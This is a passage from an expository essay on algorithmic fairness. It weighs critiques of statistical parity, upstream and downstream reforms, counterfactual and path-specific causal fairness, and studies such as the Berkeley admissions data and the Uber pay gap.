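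Premise 2 is close to true by definition, because an output correction changes decisions but nothing that came before them. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) trace the expectation that such a correction would remedy an injustice to what political philosophers call ideal theory. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and measure injustice by how far the actual world departs from it, whereas non-ideal theorists start with a particular injustice and ask what causes it, what would reduce it and who should act.

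Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most work on algorithmic fairness is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers choose an ideal, such as equal outcomes for every group. They write a formula for the gap between a model's decisions and that ideal, then adjust the model until the gap shrinks. They can do this without knowing how the gap arose or what will happen after they close it.

Removing one difference between the world and an ideal may not bring the world closer to that ideal. Fazelpour and Lipton take an example from Elizabeth Anderson. Even if a perfectly just society would ignore race, ending affirmative action at universities now may leave the effects of long-standing unequal treatment in place. Trying to remove differences from an ideal can also lead to opposite policies, because someone whose ideal is equal outcomes will adjust for race, while someone whose ideal is race-blindness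 will refuse to.

Measuring a gap also doesn't show how it arose. Fazelpour and Lipton compare two disparities in US higher education. The disparity between white and Black students stems from well-documented discrimination, while the one between white and East Asian students appears to favour the East Asian students, who have also faced discrimination. Both violate statistical parity, so a university that closed every gap regardless of how it arose would have to admit East Asian applicants at a lower rate to benefit white ones.

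Sometimes a correction works against its own purpose. Lipton and other colleagues had earlier used data from graduate admissions in computer science to test a technique for equalising the selection rates of men and women without using anyone's gender. Since the model could not favour women directly, it favoured applicants whose files resembled women's, such as those in human-computer interaction, a subfield more women had chosen. It penalised applicants in male-dominated subfields such as machine learning, including women. This counts against pursuing parity while hiding gender from the model. A university that could lawfully consider gender would not need such substitutes.

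Barocas and colleagues observe that when the number of places is roughly fixed, many fairness techniques amount to reallocation, which means giving an explicit preference to members of some groups. They think reallocation appeals to people because it requires no account of why the disparity arose, but that this also makes it crude. A uniform preference helps members of a group whether or not injustice held them back. If the model distributes the preference, a subgroup may end up worse off than before. At best, the ranking within each group stays the same.

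In the earlier example, statistical parity gave 120 extra places to members of group B who were not recorded as qualified. A decision maker with other evidence would give those places to the people who seemed strongest on it. The people most harmed by poor schooling would probably rank last.

Still, Barocas and colleagues consider it even worse to ignore qualifications that are harder for some groups to acquire, a popular alternative. Suppose that contributing to open-source software makes people better engineers, but that many open-source communities are hostile to women. An employer could take that hostility into account when comparing applicants. If it instead ignores open-source work, it will hire less able engineers on average and pass over the women who built up their skills despite the hostility.

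Many defenders of statistical parity can accept much of this objection. The rule that Hertweck and colleagues examined requires equal rates only if there is measurement bias or unjust life's bias, and Foulds and Pan make the decision depend on how likely the gap is to be unjust. Both approaches require considering the causes of a gap before closing it. The objection applies best to organisations that adopt a parity constraint without considering those causes.

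### Measuring a gap without enforcing equality

Even the critics see some use for statistical parity. Fazelpour and Lipton think identifying disparities may be a valuable first step towards finding situations that need investigation. Barocas and colleagues recommend using fairness measures as diagnostics rather than constraints, at least at first.

Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with a study of Uber by Cody Cook and colleagues, which is about pay rather than selection. Female drivers earned 7% less per active hour than men. Cook and colleagues attributed the whole gap to where people drove, how much experience they had and how fast they went, and concluded that discrimination played no part. Barocas and colleagues point out that women also left the platform far more often, which is partly why they had less experience, and that the study did not examine whether harassment by passengers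 was a reason they left. Uber could make harassment easier to report, warn drivers who speed and teach newcomers the strategies that experienced drivers use, all without first settling whether the gap counts as discrimination.

However, statistical parity misses many injustices when used as a diagnostic. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a judge who denies parole to every defendant without considering the facts of any case. The judge treats all groups equally but wrongs people in each of them. An employer may also hire from two groups at the same rate but place everyone in a workplace that is hostile to one of them.

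Enforcing equal selection rates can also remove the information that made the measure useful. Once a company has adjusted its model to select men and women at equal rates, those rates will look the same whether the underlying gap is growing or shrinking. To track the gap, the company would have to keep recording what the rates would have been without the adjustment.

### Critics who would adjust decisions anyway

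Some people who share Young's view of injustice think statistical parity demands too little. Kong discusses the version that requires equal selection rates among intersecting subgroups, such as Black women and white men. Foulds and Pan recommend this version to protect people whom broader categories overlook.

One of Kong's objections is that there is no principled way to decide when to stop dividing people into smaller subgroups. Thirty attributes with two values each produce more than a billion subgroups, and many would have few members or none. Researchers can analyse only the subgroups that are large enough, but then they leave out people who are rare in the data because of the disadvantages they face. Other people aren't recorded as a group at all. For example, when the operator of an airport body scanner has to choose "male" or "female", no passenger is recorded as non-binary, so nobody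 can compare the false alarm rate for non-binary passengers with the rate for others.

Kong also thinks dividing people into finer groups draws attention to their attributes and away from the conditions that make those attributes matter. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face analysis systems made errors on 20.8% to 34.7% of Black women and on at most 0.3% of white men. Kong suggests that poorly paid workers may contribute to this gap by collecting images of "human faces" that are mostly white and male, and that engineering teams with few Black women may not notice. Most of these people are simply doing their jobs. Equalising the error rates afterwards would not change how companies hire engineers or commission datasets.

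Kong's remaining objection is that fairness may require more than equal selection rates. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, and the department admits a third of each group, ten white men and one Black woman. This satisfies statistical parity but reproduces the make-up of a field in which Black people accounted for 1.1% of PhDs, according to a 2018 survey that Kong cites. Kong thinks a fair department may need to admit two of the three women, or even all three. If the department had 11 places and no other applicants, admitting all three women would lower the white men's selection rate from 33% to 27%.

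In *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, Kassam and Marino (2022) propose replacing parity with a test of social impact. They count the use of an algorithm as racially discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial stratification, the unequal standing of racial groups in society, whatever the intentions behind it. The test is deliberately asymmetrical because the same treatment can have different effects on groups that start from different positions. Even a perfectly accurate model can fail it. If a company's Black employees win fewer promotions because of racism, a model that correctly predicts this and screens out Black applicants will perpetuate the injustice.

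Kassam and Marino take one of their examples from the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argues that imprisonment does more damage to Black communities than to white ones. For some crimes, courts would therefore require a higher risk score before acting against a Black suspect than against a white one. In hiring, Kassam and Marino see a case for weighing the same criteria differently for different groups.

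These are also output corrections. Kassam and Marino reject parity as an account of what discrimination is, but they do not object to adjusting decisions. Their position matters for the argument at the start of this section because it shows that someone can accept Young's account of injustice and still want to change who is selected.

Kassam and Marino's test of social impact is harder to apply than statistical parity, because it requires a forecast of how a policy will affect a whole society, whereas checking parity takes two selection rates. Another legal scholar, Deborah Hellman, objects that benefits to some members of a group cannot generally make up for unfairness to others. Kassam and Marino reply that fairness may not be the central value in opposing racism. Their position is coherent, but it allows them to argue only that a policy's benefits outweigh the complaint of a person who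 loses out under it, not that the complaint is unfounded.

### Reforms before and after the decision

According to premise 3, other interventions would change the causes. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) offers a method for finding such interventions. He contrasts "formal" algorithmic fairness, which examines a decision in isolation, with a "substantive" approach, which starts from social hierarchies and examines how the decision fits into them. He mainly criticizes equal error rates and calibration, but his objection applies to any reform that changes only the decision rule.

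Green recommends that reformers reduce both the disparities people bring to a decision (the upstream response) and the harm an unfavourable decision causes (the downstream response). For university admissions, this would mean distributing school resources more equitably and creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree. The downstream response is easy to overlook if one considers only output corrections and upstream interventions. If rejected applicants had good alternatives, unequal selection rates would matter much less.

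The same method applies to defendants awaiting trial. Green cites research showing that access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime, which could narrow the racial gap in risk. Courts could also respond to high risk with support instead of jail. He reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Without these changes, courts using even a perfectly accurate risk score would jail a larger share of Black defendants, because past and present discrimination has exposed them to conditions that lead to crime.

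Green acknowledges that many desirable reforms are not achievable in the short term, so he recommends whichever incremental steps look most promising in the circumstances. He would still use formal methods where neither the disparity nor the decision reinforces a social hierarchy. This weakens the objection to statistical parity somewhat, because better schools can remove the cause of a gap only if somebody is able and willing to provide them.

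### Who has the duty to act upstream

An employer or a lender cannot reform schools. Fazelpour and Lipton ask how much of a hiring gap reflects discrimination by the education system, and how much by the employer, if schooling affects qualifications and qualifications affect hiring. We can't tell from the size of the gap. Ideal theory is little help either, since it usually assumes that nearly everyone does what justice demands. Real employers make decisions after others have failed in their duties, and it is unclear how much of those duties passes to them.

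Often no other single organisation is responsible either. Barocas and colleagues observe that teachers prefer to work in richer neighbourhoods, and that no individual school is to blame for this. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young argued that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is about future action rather than blame for the past, and people discharge it mainly by acting together. She expected more from those with more power or privilege. Kassam and Marino similarly suggest that organisations could have a forward-looking collective responsibility to eliminate racism.

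Collective responsibility explains why an employer can have duties without having done anything unusual, but not how far those duties go. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) gives the example of Amazon, which in 2016 used data on efficiency and cost to decide which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Narayanan considers Amazon's approach unjust, but he asks how much one company must do to remedy centuries of injustice, and who gets to decide.

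He answers that democratic politics should settle such questions, because the public will fiercely resist a fairness criterion it rejects, however well philosophers defend it. He notes that redistributive policies remain broadly unpopular in the United States. This is a problem for statistical parity, and at least as serious a one for upstream reform, which usually needs taxpayers' money.

Some say that a private company has no such duties because its managers should serve the shareholders. Kassam and Marino reply that managers must also act morally, and that many companies have publicly committed to opposing racism. The more difficult objection is about incentives. Barocas and colleagues note that a company that trains disadvantaged workers may lose them to competitors, which then benefit without paying for the training. Companies can avoid this by acting jointly, or the state can fund the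 training.

Who controls what is a reasonable basis for dividing these duties. Governments control the funding of public schools, so they have the main duty to change how children acquire qualifications. An organisation has a more direct duty to correct the records it creates. If a bank's clerks have overlooked men's late payments, as in one version of Binns's case, the bank can't leave the problem to the legislature.

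### Whether equal rates get in the way of reform

Most defenders of statistical parity would answer the objection by saying that society can do both at once. Under Premise 4, however, it cannot do both in practice. The best-known version of the objection comes from Virginia Eubanks, whose book *Automating Inequality* (2018) examines automated systems in US programmes for poor people, including food assistance and services for the homeless. She argues that society manages poor individuals in order "to escape our shared responsibility for eradicating poverty". As Barocas and colleagues summarise her case, these systems imply that something is wrong with the people they assess, hide the structural problem and use up money that could pay for deeper reform.

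Eubanks writes about the automation of welfare, and Narayanan extends the charge to fairness research. He argues that many companies use automated hiring tools because their hiring processes are broken and they don't know how to fix them. If the tool is already a distraction, efforts to make it fair are "a bandage for a bandage". He describes a video interview tool that gave a candidate much higher scores when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its tool's predictions are valid.

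This is also what he means by a category error. In his view, fairness belongs to an entire decision-making system, including the officials, the appeals process and the social setting, and the statistical properties of one component are only loosely connected to it. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, he argues, it would still be an open question whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not yet committed.

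Fazelpour and Lipton give the example of Pymetrics, a company that sold hiring software and relied on statistical parity alone when it described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". A customer who believed that would have little reason to look for other problems.

These cases show that companies can use equal selection rates to deflect criticism, but not that reform would have happened otherwise. Narayanan himself says that it is hard to test whether incremental improvements forestall deeper ones, and that the push for fairness may be ineffectual rather than harmful. A proper test would track spending on training, schools or better records in similar organisations or regions that did and did not adopt parity rules.

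The plausibility of the premise depends on what the two remedies compete for. They rarely compete for the same money, since changing a bank's cut-offs costs very little compared with improving a school system, and different people pay. They are more likely to compete for public attention, especially if a company can present its equal rates as proof that nothing is wrong. But attention to disparities can also create pressure for change. Narayanan credits public scrutiny and legal action for several changes, including Amazon's decision to abandon a résumé screener that was biased against women. That pressure led Amazon to drop a tool, but not to change how women enter the profession.

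The two remedies may even have to be combined. Barocas and colleagues warn that an employer that reaches equal rates but judges one group less accurately can put some of that group's members in jobs where they are likely to fail. Training after selection would reduce that risk.

### What people can claim in the meantime

Premise 5 puts the causes first, but causes can take a very long time to change. Barocas and colleagues cite a study of Jesuit missions in South America, which ended abruptly in 1767 and 1768. Some 250 years later, areas closer to a former mission still had literacy rates 10% to 15% higher than areas farther away. They also report that the median wealth of Black households in the United States is about 11% of that of white households, and that one analysis suggests the gap may never close without interventions such as reparations.

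Even a successful reform helps the next generation first. Suppose 1,000 members of group B turn 18 every year, and the government brings their schools up to group A's level for children who start at age five. The first to benefit fully will apply for university 13 years later. In the earlier example, worse schooling left 200 fewer members of B qualified in each cohort. Over 13 years, that adds up to 2,600 people for whom the reform comes too late, or at least does not fully make up for what they missed.

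These people have a strong claim to something now, but not necessarily to equal selection rates. Few of the 2,600 would get a place under statistical parity, and some who did would not be ready for it. A place may be what they need if it includes teaching, as at a university that offers remedial courses. If they would have to perform well from the first day, they may gain more from paid training or a second chance to qualify. Correcting records can often be faster than either. The case for equal rates would be stronger if they also encouraged people to acquire qualifications, a possibility that economists have modelled.

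### What a single decision maker can still do

Barocas and colleagues list many steps an organisation can take without waiting for a social movement. Most are meant to improve outcomes for everyone, and few involve changing a model.

An employer can examine its own records. Google built a highly formal recruitment process partly to combat unconscious bias. Recruiters complained that the process relied on a ranking of colleges that left out historically Black colleges and universities. Equal selection rates would not have corrected the ranking, but Google could have corrected it without anyone's permission.

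An organisation can also change the conditions under which people succeed or fail. New York City handles about 300,000 low-level offences a year, and around 40% of defendants used to miss their court dates, which automatically led to arrest warrants. Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah studied whether a clearer summons form and text message reminders would reduce missed hearings. The rate fell from 41% to 26%. A court could instead try to predict who will miss a hearing and then argue about whether its predictions are fair to each group.

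Not all such changes narrow the gap between groups. Many universities let both men and women delay their tenure decision after the birth of a child. Heather Antecol, Kelly Bedard and Jenna Stearns found that these policies raised men's tenure rates and lowered women's, presumably because fathers could spend more of the extra time on research. A university that tracked its tenure rates by gender could have noticed this effect.

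## Causal analysis of where a disparity arises

An organisation that wants to repair the cause of a disparity has to know where the disparity arises, and it cannot learn this from selection rates alone. A causal diagram shows the places where the disparity could arise. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second.

In the earlier example, the record listed 450 of group A's 1,000 members as qualified and 210 of group B's. Either of these diagrams could produce those figures:

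- Schooling: group → qualification → record → decision
- Records: group → record ← qualification, and record → decision

In the schooling diagram, B has only about 233 qualified members, and its records are as good as A's. In the records diagram, B has 500 qualified members, but the record lists only 42% of them. The same intervention would have different effects in the two cases.

| Members of B on the list | Schooling diagram | Records diagram |
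|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 210 | 210 |
| After B's schools reach A's standard | 450 | 210 |
| After B's record-keeping reaches A's standard | 210 | 450 |

Repairing the wrong link has no effect. An employer could find out which link to repair by testing some of B's 790 unlisted members. About 3% of them are qualified if the schooling diagram is correct and about 37% if the records diagram is, so even a small sample would show which diagram applies. But the test would have to be free of the existing record's faults.

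The standard example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, report that the university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments, the gap mostly vanished. One large department accepted 62% of men and 82% of women, and another accepted 6% of men and 7% of women. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants.

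Peter Bickel and colleagues analysed the data in 1975 and concluded that the admissions committees were fair on the whole and that upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded fields. The same figures would fit other explanations. Some departments may have had a reputation for treating women badly. Or the women who applied to male-dominated departments may have been better qualified than the men, in which case similar acceptance rates would conceal discrimination. The data include no measure of qualification that could rule this out.

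### Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

Some computer scientists have built causal diagrams into the definition of fairness itself. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed the best-known version in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A prediction about someone is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changing as well. In symbols,

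P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the prediction, A is the person's group, X is the rest of the record, and U stands for background factors that group membership does not cause. The left side describes the person as she is, and the right side describes the same person with her group switched from a to a′.

Suppose a causal model implies that worse schooling lowers the test score of everyone in group B by 10 points, and that a member of B scored 70. To find the score she would have had in group A, the analyst infers her background factors from her score, changes her group to A in the model, and computes the new score, which is 80. A counterfactually fair predictor must treat her like a member of A who scored 80.

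Counterfactual fairness adds a requirement about individuals, which statistical parity lacks. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that admits men and women at equal rates but, among the women, admits only those who faced few barriers. The university satisfies statistical parity but passes over the women whom the barriers held back most. Counterfactual fairness would require it to consider how each applicant's record would have looked without those barriers.

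However, counterfactual fairness does not distinguish between the schooling diagram and the records diagram. Group membership causes the whole gap in both, so the predictor removes it in both. It also still corrects only the model's outputs, a limit that Silva (2024), who helped invent the measure, acknowledges in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. An applicant whom the adjustment helps into university may face the same obstacles there that lowered her score, and a business owner who gets a loan may still face customers' prejudice. Silva suggests that institutions should share the cost of failure, for example through public funds that back such loans, or schemes that let struggling students transfer to a more suitable programme.

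Path-specific fairness lets group membership affect the decision along some paths in the diagram but not others. An employer could prohibit the path from group to record and permit the one from group to qualification, which would correct for measurement bias but not for life's bias.

At Berkeley, sex could affect admission directly, through how the committee treated applicants, or indirectly, through which department applicants chose. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe two ways to isolate the direct effect. One is to imagine that everyone applied to the mathematics department and compare how men and women would fare. The other is to keep each applicant's choice of department and change only the sex the committee sees.

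The two definitions lead to different conclusions about Berkeley. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, in this example, counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity if sex and the other variables have no hidden common causes. Under that assumption, the gap between 44% and 35% is enough to show that admissions were not counterfactually fair. A path-specific measure that permits the effect of department choice would show much less unfairness.

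### Whether counterfactual fairness reduces to statistical parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that causal modeling adds very little. They prove that counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity if the background factors are independent of group membership. If predictions depend only on factors that are equally common in every group, they will have the same distribution in every group.

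Their argument for the converse is less convincing. They take any predictor that satisfies statistical parity and define its output as the background factor. Since the output is independent of group membership, a rule that repeats it will give the same answer whichever group a person is assigned to. They conclude that, with this small change, any predictor that satisfies statistical parity is also counterfactually fair.

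Silva replies that calling a number a background factor does not make it one. He considers a predictor that rescales scores within each group, so that each score measures how far a person is above or below their own group's average. This achieves statistical parity. Suppose a member of B scores two standard deviations above B's average. Counterfactual fairness requires that she would also have scored two standard deviations above A's average if she had belonged to A. But if the correlation between people's scores in the two situations is only 0.5, we should expect her to have scored only one standard deviation above A's average. Nobody can be observed in both situations, so neither data nor an experiment can reveal the correlation.

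Rosenblatt and Witter disagree with Silva less than the titles of their papers suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor satisfying statistical parity may fail counterfactual fairness once the causal model is specified. Their theorem applies when the analyst can choose the model. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity in the basic case, but not when the measure permits some causal paths or when the predictor uses variables that influence group membership.

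Rosenblatt and Witter also compared algorithms on several data sets, including one about law students. Two simple rescaling methods were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. Silva objects that Rosenblatt and Witter replaced one of the original algorithms with a method that only hides group membership from the model, which he and his colleagues had wanted to avoid.

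Under the assumptions of *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), counterfactual fairness amounts to statistical parity among people who share the same value of a background variable, which the analyst calculates from each person's records and group. A company could then use existing techniques for statistical parity, but it would need the causal model to calculate that variable. In the basic case, unequal selection rates are therefore evidence against counterfactual fairness, but equal rates do not establish it.

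### Tracing the pay gap among Uber drivers

Causal diagrams can also guide repairs when they aren't used to define fairness. Cook and colleagues, for example, traced the 7% gap in hourly pay between male and female Uber drivers along several causal paths, using records of trips in the United States, mainly in Chicago. Uber's algorithm assigned trips without considering a driver's gender or experience, so any effect of gender had to come from somewhere else.

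Cook and colleagues traced the gap to location, experience and driving speed using a Gelbach decomposition, which divides an average difference into parts associated with each of several variables. Rider cancellations and the time of the week had no significant effect. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue in *A broader view of discrimination* that the paths through location, experience and speed could all involve discrimination.

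| Path | What the study found | How it could involve discrimination | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Women drove less in areas that paid better but were less safe, almost entirely because they lived in safer areas and worked near home | Danger restricts women more than men | Make neighbourhoods safer |
| Experience | Men worked more hours a week and were less likely to quit, though both sexes learned equally fast from each trip | Harassment by riders may drive women away | Act on reports of harassment, and teach all drivers good strategies |
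| Speed | Men drove faster and so completed more trips | Riders may penalise women who drive aggressively, or Uber may be rewarding unsafe driving | Warn drivers who speed |

As Barocas and colleagues point out, people can support any of these remedies without agreeing that the gap is discriminatory. Someone who thinks men simply like driving fast can still want Uber to discourage speeding. This is a strong argument for remedies that are cheap or have other benefits, but a weaker one for expensive remedies. Making neighbourhoods safer takes public money, and people who have to pay for it will ask whether the gap is unjust and whether it is their responsibility.

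The decomposition also does not show how much effect each remedy would have. It shows how much of the gap is associated with differences in experience, but not how many women would stay if Uber dealt with harassment better. Cook and colleagues did not present their analysis as causal, and Barocas and colleagues drew the diagram themselves.

The study could also miss the most important effect. Hourly pay differed by 7%, whereas men's and women's participation rates differed by a factor of 2.7. If riders' behaviour leads women to leave the platform, most of the harm will fall on people who no longer appear in the pay data. An experiment that changed the names riders see would also miss this harm, although it could show whether riders cancel more often on women.

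### The objection that sex and race are not separate causes

The Berkeley diagrams contain an arrow from sex to department choice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this arrow reflects a mistake about what sex is. Causal diagrams require modularity, which means that any one causal relationship could change while the others stayed the same. A diagram that starts with sex therefore assumes that sex is a trait people have in isolation, and that it would mean the same thing if it no longer affected which subjects people study.

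Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the mistake with religion. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, a relationship they call constitutive. Someone who instead diagrams these practices and beliefs as effects of being Catholic might try to estimate the effect of Catholicism apart from them. But that diagram would imply that if all Catholics began attending a synagogue on Saturdays, Catholicism would be otherwise unchanged.

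They think sex works in the same way. Part of what it means to be a woman in our society is that people regard some careers as suitable for women and others as not. An employer who rejects people with attached earlobes may be irrational, but we don't usually call that discrimination, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics, rejecting them would be a different kind of wrong. So the "direct effect" of sex is morally important because of its "indirect effects".

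On this view, it is unclear why we should ask how women applying to Berkeley would fare if they applied to mathematics as often as men. Mathematics would then have a different social meaning, and so would being a woman. Kohler-Hausmann had made a similar objection about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, arguing that the main problem is not the practical difficulty of changing someone's race while keeping everything else the same.

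The disagreement affects what counts as evidence. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) describes a 2018 National Academy of Sciences report on policing, which said there was a large literature on racial disparities but often little data on whether race influences policing "in a causal sense". If the objection is right, evidence may appear to be lacking partly because of an overly narrow idea of how race could influence policing.

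### Replies by Weinberger and by Mossé and colleagues

Hiring experiments seem to show that researchers can study race as a cause. In a well-known example, researchers randomly assigned names to fictional résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that such experiments change a signal of race rather than anyone's race, and that this is enough to test whether employers respond to the signal. He considers his account compatible with the view that race is socially constructed, and accepts that deciding what counts as a signal of race takes sociological and moral judgement.

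*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) doubts that Weinberger's reply answers the objection. To keep race separate from its signals, Weinberger would have to treat names, universities, neighbourhoods and social status as signals of race rather than parts of it. Race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that view, so the reply seems to assume they are wrong.

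Mossé and colleagues propose describing race at two levels, and illustrate the idea with a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson object, we can correctly say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. But it would make no sense to put "red" and "crimson" in one diagram and change the first while holding the second fixed. Instead we can draw one diagram for shades and another for colours, and specify which shades belong to which colour. The two diagrams are consistent if replacing a shade of red with a shade of blue has the same effect on the bird whichever shades we choose.

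Race would belong in the higher-level diagram, and names, appearance, education and social position would belong in the lower-level one. Changing the name on a résumé is then one way to change the applicant's race as employers encounter it. Modularity has to hold only within each diagram, so race can consist partly of names and education and still be a cause.

This solves the logical problem but leaves an empirical one. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" changes the race an employer is likely to infer, and so does replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. If the two changes have very different effects on callbacks, there is no single effect of race for the experiment to measure. Mossé and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects of race are consistent enough across settings.

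Which people to compare is also a moral question. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the US Supreme Court considered whether an employer that fired a gay man had discriminated by sex. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. The dissenting justices compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. A causal diagram can represent both comparisons precisely, but it cannot determine which one matters.

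Mossé and colleagues accept this, which brings them close to their opponents. In a later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they do not consider tests of discrimination impossible. They object to researchers who present such tests as value-free, when every test relies on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment.

The objection is also much weaker against the schooling and records diagrams than against counterfactual fairness, because an employer can ask what would happen if B's schools improved without asking what would happen if a member of B had belonged to A.

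### Choosing interventions with a causal model

*Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) builds a method on this distinction. The method, called "impact remediation", uses social groups only to divide people up when measuring a disparity. Its causal model represents the effect of an intervention on each group without treating race or sex as a cause. An optimisation program then searches for the set of interventions that narrows the disparity most within a budget.

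Their introductory example is a company that receives too few applications from one gender. Across two universities, 7.9% of students in group A apply, compared with 16% in group B. The company can afford a booth at only one university's career fair. According to the causal model, a booth at the first university would raise A's rate to 15.7% and B's to 24%, leaving the gap at about eight percentage points. A booth at the second would reduce the gap to six points, so the company should go there. The company still aims for a kind of statistical parity, but pursues it by changing who applies rather than by adjusting its decisions.

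Bynum and colleagues then applied the method to data on 490 public schools in New York City from 2017–18. They imagined that the government could pay for calculus teachers at up to 100 schools, and used the share of students taking college entrance exams as a rough measure of access to higher education. That share was about 25% for Black, Hispanic and Native American students and as high as 40% for Asian students. They compared the method with an earlier one that maximises the total benefit. The disparity score below adds up the differences between all pairs of groups.

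| How the program chose schools | Disparity score | Exam-taking overall | Black students | Students of two or more races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No funding | 1.429 | no change | no change | no change |
| Smallest disparity | 1.386 | +0.66% | +1.76% | −1.35% |
| Smallest disparity with no group worse off | 1.394 | +0.85% | +1.78% | no change |
| Largest total benefit | 1.435 | +0.97% | +1.21% | +0.47% |

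Maximising the total benefit slightly increased the disparity, even though every group gained. Minimising the disparity made one group worse off until Bynum and colleagues prohibited this, so levelling down is a risk for upstream interventions too. Dividing students by gender as well as race noticeably changed which schools the program selected.

The predicted effects of the hypothetical policy were small, reducing the disparity by at most 3%. It is odd that hiring calculus teachers would make any group less likely to take the exams, and this prediction may reflect the fitted equations more than the students' behavior. Bynum and colleagues warn that the results depend on the model. Their method avoids assumptions about how race works as a cause, but it still needs a good estimate of an intervention's effects, which comparing existing schools may not provide.

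### Measuring the places where people live

*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should measure "social determinants", the features of places and institutions that shape people's lives, such as a neighbourhood's schools or its distance from a hospital. Two Black women may live in very different conditions, and a poor white family may face the same bad schools as its Black neighbours. Comparing groups by race and sex misses both facts. Standard data sets also often leave out people's addresses.

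They support the proposal with a mathematical model of university admissions that makes four assumptions:

1. Applicants live in a rich region or a poor one. Members of an underrepresented minority are relatively more concentrated in the poor region, and there are fewer of them than of other applicants overall.
2. Within each region, academic preparation is independent of race.
3. At any given cut-off score, a larger share of applicants from the rich region than from the poor region would pass.
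4. A selective college has fewer places than applicants, while another college admits everyone.

The selective college reserves places for the minority. Let η be the size of this quota relative to the minority's share of applicants, so that η = 1 gives every group the same selection rate and η = 1.5 gives the minority half as many places again. Let η′ be the corresponding figure for everyone else, which falls as η rises. The theorem states that non-minority applicants from the poor region will face a higher cut-off than minority applicants from the rich region unless, at some score,

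(share of the rich region that passes) / (share of the poor region that passes) ≥ η / η′.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority and the college has 100 places. With η = 1.5, it admits 30 of the 200 minority applicants (15%) and 70 of the 800 others (8.75%), so η/η′ is about 1.71. If people in the rich region are 1.5 times as likely to pass around the relevant cut-offs, the poor non-minority applicants face the higher bar, but if people in the rich region are twice as likely to pass, the minority applicants from that region face it.

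The quota becomes more likely to burden poor non-minority applicants as conditions improve and the regions become less unequal, which Tang and colleagues call a paradox. A larger quota also makes the burden more likely.

The paradox depends on an assumption beyond the four stated, that the college admits the same proportion of each racial group from both regions. This means setting a lower cut-off for the poor region. If the college instead used one cut-off for each racial group across both regions, non-minority applicants from the poor region would face a higher cut-off than minority applicants from the rich region, however unequal the regions were.

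Statistical parity corresponds to η = 1. The condition then always holds, because the ratio on the right is 1 and the rich region does better by assumption. So the theorem counts against quotas that go beyond equal selection rates, but not against equal rates themselves, as long as the college adjusts for region. Without that adjustment, even equal rates produce the burden. Under this model, a college that pursues statistical parity therefore has a good reason to consider where applicants live.

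The second assumption is also strong. It excludes racial discrimination within a school or neighbourhood, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge is important. If such discrimination exists, a minority student from the rich region may have overcome obstacles that the model does not include.

Their evidence from real data is more limited. Using 2023 census data from California, they plotted the incomes of African American women in areas with low, medium and high deprivation, each with at least 100,000 residents. A larger share of the women had low incomes in the more deprived areas. This shows that grouping people only by race and sex hides large differences in income, but not that the areas caused those differences, since people with low incomes often can't afford to live elsewhere.

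Tang and colleagues also studied about 54,000 breast cancer screenings of some 45,000 patients at OSF HealthCare, a US hospital network, between 2012 and 2022. Among white women, the average age at first screening differed by more than three years between the least and most deprived areas, and the median by nearly five. The network used the same screening guideline everywhere, so the guideline cannot explain the gap. They suggest that poor transport and access to care may be responsible.

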